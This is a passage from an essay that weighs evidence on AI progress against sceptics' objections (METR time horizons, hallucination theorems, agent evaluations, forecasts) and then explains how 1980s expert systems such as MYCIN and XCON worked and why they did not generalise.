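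Progress in pretraining then sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

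This is strong evidence against a lasting wall, though the new pace may not continue. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Between GPT-4 in early 2023 and the 0.76 model in 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, twice the slow rate but about a quarter of the fast one. The measurements also come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, but the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is.

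### How errors add up

LeCun's objection about reliability rests on the same arithmetic as the long Tower of Hanoi solutions, applied to every token a model writes. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the whole answer has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of being right. LeCun concluded in 2023 that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

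The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step can correct an earlier one. If a system can correct its mistakes, how well it finds them can matter more than how often it makes them. Suppose a checker examines every step, never rejects a correct one and catches 90% of errors, and the model redoes each rejected step. Only about 0.1% of the accepted steps are then wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises to 90%. If the checker catches only 30% of errors, the chance is 49%.

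Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they write thousands of extra tokens, whereas LeCun's argument implies that longer answers should be more likely to go wrong. The models often follow a bad line of reasoning, detect a contradiction and go back.

But correlated errors can also help the sceptics' case. A model that has misunderstood a task will probably misunderstand it again when it checks the result. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Automatic tests and proof checkers provide an independent check, but many tasks can't be checked this way.

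### Theorems about false statements

Marcus often complains about hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce. Some people cite two theoretical papers as proof that hallucinations will never go away.

In "Hallucination is Inevitable" (2024), Ziwei Xu and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a hallucination and proved that every language model must hallucinate on some questions. The proof lists all possible models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

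The same proof works for any computer program that always gives an answer, including an expert system or a hybrid, so it offers no reason to prefer symbolic AI. It also relies on questions and answers constructed to defeat the models, and gives no error rate for questions people actually ask. It even counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, although it misleads nobody.

Adam Kalai and colleagues came closer to the practical problem in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025). Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai's team showed that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give that answer zero points, the same as a wrong answer, and a right answer one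 point. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right, because at 75% the expected gain is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are avoidable, since a model can decline to answer. OpenAI illustrated this with a test of factual questions. Its o4-mini model almost never declined, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It made about a third as many errors, though it got no more of the questions right. Declining to answer makes a model safer to use, but a person still has to find the missing answers.

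### Success half the time

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the models' success rates. A model's horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

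Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which in its original study were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. It does not report them at 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

A rough estimate is still possible. METR's curve has the form

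```
P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
```

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of *h*, then β is about 0.86. In 2025 Ord proposed a simpler model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of the task, so that P(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*). For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the two formulas give:

| Success rate | METR's type of curve | Constant failure rate |
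|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, and even the 80% figures are less reliable than they look. METR (2026) warns that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The 50% figures are also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

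METR has found that time horizons at an 80% success rate grow about as fast as those at 50%, and expects the same at higher rates. If so, and if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would need about two years to reach a 99% success rate on tasks they now complete 50% of the time. Unreliability would then delay AGI by a few years, much less than many sceptics expect.

But these assumptions are open to challenge. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care METR took with its tasks but objected to measuring difficulty by human time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stressed that the tasks are unrealistic, as METR had acknowledged. A computer can score all of them, none involves other people, and few penalise a single mistake.

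### From tests to real work

METR's later research gives the critics some support. In March 2026 it found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, according to METR's *Notes*. In November it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of his better forecasts, Marcus predicted in 2025 that the new reasoning models would do best in mathematics and programming, where a company can generate verified answers to train on, and would struggle with open-ended problems.

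AI companies have begun to publish results from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users.

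In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and, even after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Specialists can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR's tasks reflect, which explains part of the gap but not all of it.

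OpenAI's figures don't fit a constant failure rate either. If agents succeed at 46% of three-hour tasks, Ord's formula predicts that they will succeed at 21% of six-hour tasks, but the actual figure is roughly 35%. The formula also predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes, but agents only reach that rate on tasks of roughly 16 minutes. Task length therefore explains less about whether agents succeed than either LeCun's argument or METR's graph suggests. Agents fail at some short tasks and complete some long ones, so an employer can't tell from the length of a job whether to delegate it to an agent.

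The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tested a wider range of work, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 at 1.7%. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours, and GPT-5's horizon in METR's tests was a little over two hours, so METR's curve implied a success rate of about 20%. Since METR tests mostly software, the difference suggests that progress in programming was a poor guide to progress in other trades. The models tested are now more than a year old.

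Epoch AI published newer results in November 2026. Its staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were almost equal on Epoch's index of test scores. The models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them poor at checking their own errors. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

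Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere found similar faults when they gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the agents proposed promising directions, dropped them after testing them on poor data, and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. The agents also stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work.

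Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2, described in One Useful Thing, show the same pattern in a more favourable light. He asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water systems local governments plan to build. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had produced it, but he stopped the trial before the model could try to run the business. The model also wrote an original study of how fees affect company registrations. The study was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. When he asked for a literature course, the first version was accurate but dull. Each fault took minutes to fix once he pointed it out, but the model had not noticed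 any of them.

These are one enthusiast's impressions, but they match Epoch's grading on what is missing. The models now do most of the work on many tasks but still need someone to judge the result. That is slower progress than the test scores suggest, but far more than the "mild improvements" Marcus saw in early 2025.

### Forecasts and bets

AI's promoters have a long history of overpromising, as in the 1980s. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, which did not happen. In September 2026, however, OpenAI announced that it had met a goal set a year earlier, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is much harder.

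Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In January 2022, LeCun told Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, not even "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year. Marcus's short-range forecasts have been better. In March 2024 he correctly predicted that the year would bring several models at GPT-4's level, a price war and no robust solution to hallucinations. In February 2025 he thought a "major correction" might come soon, but it had not arrived when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

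Many forecasters who take AGI seriously have also been too cautious. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version. Naam cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

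Marcus has also offered public bets. In 2022 he challenged Musk to bet $100,000 on whether AGI would arrive by the end of 2029, but Musk did not respond. At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different bet. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, and Marcus needs about 9%.

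A panel of judges will decide, so neither man has won yet. Marcus wins if the judges reject any three tasks. One task is a version of the "comprehension challenge" that Marcus proposed in 2014, in which an AI has to follow a new film and explain its jokes and twists. He told Hoffmann that this was still beyond the models of the time. Other tasks are to learn almost any new video game within hours, turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert user. The advances of 2026 make the games and the proofs look achievable. But the list also includes writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, all with little or no human help.

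## How the expert systems of the 1980s worked

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s had some of the features that sceptics find lacking in language models. A doctor who used MYCIN, a Stanford University program that recommended antibiotics, could ask why it needed a piece of information and see the rule it was trying to apply. XCON planned the assembly of computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and when it made a mistake, an engineer could find the faulty rule and rewrite it. Both programs were much narrower than a human mind, but they belonged to a tradition that had a general theory of intelligence.

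### Symbols and knowledge

The theory comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped write the Logic Theorist in the 1950s. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying those expressions. An expression can designate an object, meaning the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. It can also designate a process the machine can carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to meeting this definition.

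Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "general" to mean the scope of human intelligence, so their subject was AGI in that sense. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to be generally intelligent.

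Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors know to look for a germ but not which one they will find. They called their hypothesis an empirical claim that could be false, but a successful neural network would not clearly refute it or Fodor and Pylyshyn's thesis. A failed symbolic program would not clearly refute Newell and Simon's hypothesis either, because a defender can say that the program's symbols need better organisation.

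The hypothesis also did not specify what a program should contain. Newell and Simon's early programs relied on general search methods that suited many kinds of problem. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to believe that a program's power depended much more on the amount of knowledge it contained about its subject than on its method of reasoning.

Feigenbaum's main example was DENDRAL, which he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began in the mid-1960s. A mass spectrometer bombards an unknown compound with fast electrons and records the fragments. DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge to work out which molecular structures could have produced them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes it as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods, and credits Feigenbaum with the term "knowledge engineering", which means turning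 an expert's knowledge into a form a program can use. His view offered hope of building useful programs soon, but less hope of AGI, because a machine with human breadth would need an enormous amount of knowledge that someone would have to write down.

### Rules, facts and an engine

A typical expert system keeps its general knowledge apart from the facts of the case. The knowledge base contains the rules, which stay the same from one case to the next. The working memory contains the facts of the current case, such as a patient's age, along with any conclusions the program has drawn so far. The inference engine determines which rules apply and adds their conclusions to the working memory.

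An engine can work through rules in either direction. Suppose the rules are "if A then B" and "if B then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts with the data. It finds A in the working memory, adds B, and then adds C. In backward chaining, it starts with a goal, such as finding out whether C is true. C follows from B, and B follows from A, so the engine looks for A or asks the user.

Both methods reach the same conclusion here, but they suit different tasks. XCON received a complete list of the parts a customer had ordered, so it could start from the data. A doctor could tell MYCIN many facts about a patient, most of them irrelevant, so MYCIN started from a goal and prompted the doctor only for the facts it needed.

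### From a goal to a question

MYCIN covered blood infections and meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat these infections before a laboratory has identified the cause. By 1978 the program had almost 500 rules.

*The Structure of the MYCIN System*, by van Melle, includes a consultation about bacteria from a patient's blood. At one point, MYCIN was trying to establish whether the bacteria needed treatment, and it worked backwards through three rules. In simplified form, the chain was:

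```
goal: do the bacteria need treatment?
  rule 90:  if the infection is known                     (yes)
            and the identity of the bacteria is known     (yes)
            and they are causing significant disease      (unknown)
            then they need treatment                      [1.0]

subgoal: are they causing significant disease?
  rule 32:  if the sample came from a sterile source      (yes)
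            and the bacteria are not a contaminant        (unknown)
            then they are causing significant disease     [0.9]

subgoal: are they a contaminant?
  rule 39:  if the sample is blood                        (yes)
            and the bacteria are gram-positive            (yes)
            and penicillinase was added to the sample     (unknown)
            then they are a contaminant                   [0.4]

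question for the doctor: was penicillinase added?
```

A contaminant is a microbe that got into the sample from somewhere else, such as the patient's skin. "Gram-positive" describes how bacteria react to a standard stain, and penicillinase is an enzyme that destroys penicillin. For each subgoal, the engine looked up the rules whose conclusions concerned it. No rule could establish whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, so the program asked the doctor. If the doctor didn't know, MYCIN ignored rule 39 and tried others.

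Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY, and the program would display rule 39. Typing WHY again brought up rule 32, and a third WHY brought up rule 90. The command HOW displayed the grounds for an earlier conclusion. Here it showed that the doctor had been unsure what the bacteria were, and that MYCIN had used another rule to identify them as a type of streptococcus, with a certainty of only 0.29.

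### Combining uncertain evidence

The numbers in square brackets are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the team needed a way to calculate with these phrases.

Uncertainty about a rule's conditions makes its conclusion less certain. Under one rule, an organism that is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen is *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.6. Suppose the stain and shape are certain, but the ability to grow without oxygen has a certainty of 0.8. The engine takes the lowest of the three values, 0.8, and multiplies it by 0.6 to get 0.48.

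When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *X* and *Y*, the combined certainty is *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*). For 0.6 and 0.4, this gives:

```
0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76
```

The 0.6 is 0.4 short of complete certainty, and the other rule closes 40% of that gap. Combining the rules in the opposite order gives the same result.

The formula treats each rule as independent evidence, which is often wrong. Fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so a doctor who knows one learns less from the other. Weak evidence also adds up too fast. Ten rules with a certainty of 0.2 each combine to give 0.89, and twenty give 0.99.

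The certainty factors in MYCIN's rules reflected more than probability. They gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns, because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's retrospective, concedes that the team's attempt to justify the factors by probability theory was flawed, but argues that they were good enough to separate strong hypotheses from weak ones and that experts needed only four or five degrees of certainty. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, by Heckerman and MYCIN's original author, Edward Shortliffe, later favoured belief networks, which follow the laws of probability and can represent how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

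### Ten cases of meningitis

The best evidence that MYCIN gave good advice comes from a 1979 study by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They chose ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each, from MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, two less senior doctors, a medical student, and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a program.

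The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. The best specialist scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. These results are good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists on such cases, but not that it was better.

The scores were low partly because the raters disagreed. In one case MYCIN and four of the raters recommended penicillin, but the other four raters wanted a second drug as well and judged penicillin alone unacceptable. Everyone worked from a written summary of each case, so the study did not test whether MYCIN could get the right information from a busy doctor.

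MYCIN never entered routine use. Its developers had planned a trial on hospital wards but retired its medical rules in 1978 without holding one. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes the decision to what they had learned about bringing such programs into clinical practice. A consultation took 50 questions or more, and the doctor had to type the answers. The developers had put off the difficult job of linking the program to the three Stanford computers that held pharmacy and laboratory records. A doctor who saw that a line of questions was fruitless could not interrupt to enter the fact that would end it. Yu and colleagues also listed cost, legal implications and acceptance by doctors as unresolved problems.

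### Assembling computers with XCON

XCON, by contrast, became part of a company's daily work. DEC let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of its systems were one of a kind. Many orders lacked a necessary part or included parts that did not work together. DEC had tried to check orders with conventional programs and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began to write a rule-based program, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports that the program had 772 rules and descriptions of 420 components by June 1980, and that a typical system contained about 90 components.

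XCON worked by forward chaining, in a cycle of three steps. The engine found every rule whose conditions matched the working memory, chose one of them (a step known as conflict resolution) and carried out its action. The action changed the working memory, so different rules could match on the next cycle. This simplified example is based on one of McDermott's rules, about disk drives that can connect to two controllers:

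```
working memory:  the task is to connect disk drives
                 drive 1 is dual-port and unconnected
                 controller 1 is free
                 controller 2 is free

rule A:  if the task is to connect disk drives
         and a drive is unconnected
         and a controller is free
         then connect the drive to the controller

rule B:  if the task is to connect disk drives
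         and a dual-port drive is unconnected
         and two controllers are free
         then connect the drive to both controllers

rule C:  if the task is to connect disk drives
         then change the task to fitting cables
```

All three rules match. McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* that the engine chooses a matching rule over another if it uses all the other's facts plus more, on the assumption that it is meant for this particular situation. Rule B uses all four facts, so the engine applies it and connects the drive to both controllers. On the next cycle no drive is unconnected, so rules A and B no longer match, and rule C changes the task to fitting cables. Other rules added missing parts to an order.

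XCON took about 1,000 cycles to process a typical order, with an average of three possible next steps at each. It could not have tried every sequence, but its rules contained enough knowledge to pick an acceptable step, so it rarely had to undo one. This supports Feigenbaum's view of knowledge, at least for tasks in which an expert can tell at each stage what to do next.

Matching could still have made the program very slow. Suppose each of the 772 rules has five conditions and the working memory contains 300 facts. An engine that compares every condition with every fact makes more than a million comparisons per cycle, and repeats nearly all of them on the next cycle even though only a few facts have changed. The Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon, avoids this repetition by storing matches, including partial ones in which only some of a rule's conditions hold.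 When a fact changes, the algorithm updates only the matches affected. If three facts change, it has to compare three facts with the rules instead of 300, though storing the matches takes extra memory. McDermott reported that a cycle took about 150 milliseconds on average, and that cycle time was essentially independent of the number of rules and facts.

XCON's April 1979 prototype had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott then showed its output to DEC's experts, asked them what was wrong, and added or changed rules. By the end of September, XCON had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised to find that special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

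Six experts then checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. After McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected the rules and component descriptions, XCON configured the same orders correctly. That result shows how easily they could repair the program, but not how often it would get new orders wrong.

DEC began to use XCON regularly in January 1980. According to *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's report from inside the company, XCON had 2,500 rules by the middle of the decade and configured every VAX-11 computer that DEC made in the United States. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university course page, says that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was 95% to 98% accurate, and saved an estimated $25 million a year. At that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the orders would have contained mistakes. The saving is less certain, because it depends on what the alternative would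 have cost.

### The boom

XCON's success helped persuade other companies that AI could make money. Polit dates the rush to about 1982, when the popular press took up the subject and American corporations began to develop expert systems. In the same year, the Japanese government launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers that would run many steps of logical reasoning at once. European governments also increased their research funding. By one estimate, two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies eventually used expert systems.

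Much of the industry sold shells, which are expert systems without the rules. The MYCIN team had made an early one, EMYCIN, by removing the medical knowledge and keeping the inference engine and explanation commands. With new rules, the same engine could interpret lung function tests or advise engineers on structural analysis. It worked best when the possible answers fitted on a fixed list, like MYCIN's 120 organisms, and the subject was narrow enough for someone to write the rules in a reasonable time.

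Software Memories' *AI memories* names Teknowledge, Intellicorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group as the leading start-ups. Their customers often ran the software on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI at the time. Symbolics, Xerox and Texas Instruments sold them.

XCON was far from typical. According to Software Memories, only a few expert systems had thousands of rules, so a company that counted as a user might have had a program with a few dozen. Skilled staff were also scarce. DEC set up a 14-week AI course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people to maintain its systems. The market shrank sharply at the end of the decade.

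### Reasons, repetition and repair

An expert system can explain an answer by showing the steps that produced it. *Methods for Generating Explanations* notes that a program can explain an action just by printing the rules behind it, if those rules adequately show why it took the action. A language model's chain of thought is not guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer, as Kambhampati's experiment with wrong reasoning steps showed.

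But MYCIN could not justify the rules themselves, as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. Doctors avoid it because it can permanently stain developing teeth, but a user who asked for an explanation could see only the rule. MYCIN's rule format also did not distinguish between causes, definitions and statistical patterns, so its explanations were easy to read but not always informative.

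Expert systems of this type were also repeatable. With the same rules and facts, MYCIN gave the same advice every time, whereas a language model's answer can change with the wording of a question or between two attempts at the same one. Yu and colleagues thought this systematic approach helped to explain MYCIN's performance, because the program always checked for rare diseases. In one of their cases, MYCIN's rules took into account a week of headaches before admission, a subtle sign of tuberculous meningitis. A faulty rule produces the same error for every patient it applies to, but repeatability makes the error much easier to trace.

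Of these advantages, correcting knowledge one rule at a time is the hardest to reproduce in a neural network, where an adjustment to fix one answer can damage others. McDermott could often repair XCON by replacing a rule that treated two situations alike with a separate rule for each. But the rules were less independent than they looked. MYCIN normally disregarded any conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 or less. Two rules that each gave 0.1 combined to 0.19, so an expert adding another weak rule had to know what the existing ones contributed. In XCON, a new rule could stop an older, more general one from running. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON on their own, and maintenance became harder as the program grew.

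## Why expert systems did not become general

Expert systems declined partly because computers and research budgets changed. Those changes have little bearing on whether rules could have led to AGI in Newell and Simon's sense, a machine with the scope of human intelligence. A technology can fail commercially and still succeed later, as neural networks did. But expert systems also had technical problems that better funding would not have solved.

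### The second AI winter

In 1984, while the boom was still growing, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on how it might end, later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case in which Japan's Fifth Generation project came to nothing, every start-up failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people already called this scenario an "AI Winter", but he thought it unlikely. His Yale colleague Roger Schank was more worried. Large companies had staffed their new AI groups with people who had little training in the field, and he expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior defence officials when the results disappointed them.

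John McDermott, who wrote XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. When an audience member asked for other successful expert systems, he named several, but he didn't know how much most of them were used or what they saved. Three years later, *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described the Hubble system as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to go into operation.

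Much of Drew McDermott's worst case came true. The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same kind of software. That was a failure of specialised hardware more than of expert systems. In the same year, Jack Schwartz took over the computing office of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He regarded expert systems as merely clever programming and cut AI funding deeply. Researchers call this period the second AI winter, because funding had also fallen in the 1970s.

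The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992. Its engineers had built parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but not the promised machines that would hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. This result suggests that slow inference was not the main obstacle. At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University had already criticised the belief that 30,000 rules and a faster machine would be enough.

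### Getting knowledge into rules

Developers of expert systems spent much of their time finding out what experts knew and turning it into rules, a problem they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts leave out whatever seems obvious to them, and a program can't fill the gaps.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd's *CYC* (1985) showed how much work it takes to encode even a simple text for a computer. The team started with a three-sentence encyclopedia article on coke, the fuel used to smelt metal. They had to change "hard" to "hard compared with other solid fuels", since coke is soft compared with diamond. They also had to add facts that the article left unstated, such as that half a lump of coke is still coke, and that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients. They found six possible meanings for another article's statement that grebes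 have small wings, and decided that the writer meant small in proportion to the body, compared with other water birds.

### Failure outside the domain

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reported in 1983 that when he tested MYCIN on a case of cholera, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient might well have died of dehydration first. MYCIN's rules covered the choice of antibiotics, and its developers assumed that a doctor would handle the rest of the treatment.

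Researchers use the term "brittleness" for this tendency to fail badly just outside the intended subject. In an example that Lenat often used, a program for diagnosing skin diseases is asked about a rusty car and concludes that the car has measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper on Lenat's later work, lists examples of what such a program doesn't know, including that wet metal may rust and that inanimate objects don't get diseases. The program also has no way to detect that the question is outside its subject, so it answers with its usual confidence. Marcus makes much the same complaint about language models.

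One remedy was to let a program fall back on basic principles, such as physics or physiology, when its specialised rules did not cover a problem. But Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reported that these programs reasoned in such small steps that they were usually too slow for large practical problems.

### Rules that interact

By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and DEC's engineers changed roughly half of them every year to keep up with new products. That is about 12 changes every working day. Each change could affect when other rules ran, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules:

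| Rules | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| 750 (XCON in 1979) | about 281,000 |
| 6,200 (XCON in 1987) | about 19.2 million |

Most pairs of rules never applied to the same situation, but the engineers had to know which pairs did. DEC developed a new programming language to make the rules easier to maintain, and began to rewrite XCON in it. In 1989 the program was still saving the company tens of millions of dollars a year, so the maintenance was worth paying for. A general system would need far more rules, and the savings from most of them would not cover their cost so directly.

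### No learning and no perception

XCON did not learn from the orders it processed, and improved only when an engineer changed its rules or component descriptions. Symbolic programs could learn in principle. One of the most striking examples was Lenat's earlier program Eurisko, which searched for new rules of thumb and used them to guide its further search. It designed fleets that won a national war-gaming tournament in 1981 and 1982. According to the obituary *Douglas B. Lenat*, Eurisko found possibilities no person had thought of, but needed human judgement to guide it. Lenat concluded that a program needs a great deal of common sense before it can learn much by itself.

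MYCIN could reason about gram-positive bacteria only after a person had looked through a microscope and typed in the result. Rules for recognising things in an image are much harder to write than rules for choosing a drug. Belle and Marcus give the example of a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. Recording one image takes only 256 true-or-false statements, but there are 2²⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10⁷⁷, and nobody can say in terms of pixels which of them show a cat. Belle and Marcus conclude that an approach based purely on experts' knowledge is unlikely to succeed with such data unless it uses neural networks to process them.

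### The frame problem

A general system must also keep track of a changing world. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out in 1969 that this is surprisingly hard in logic, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Suppose a robot carries a cup from the kitchen to the study. A rule can state that the cup is then in the study, but the rule does not imply that the cup is still blue or that the kitchen light is still on. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, a programmer might need nearly 100,000 extra rules to state what each action leaves unchanged.

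STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, avoided most of these rules by listing only what each action changes:

```
action:    carry the cup from the kitchen to the study
requires:  the robot and the cup are in the kitchen
deletes:   the robot is in the kitchen; the cup is in the kitchen
adds:      the robot is in the study; the cup is in the study
```

The program assumes that everything not on its list of changes stays the same. This works well if the list is complete, but if there is a spoon in the cup, someone has to remember to list that when the cup moves, the spoon does too.

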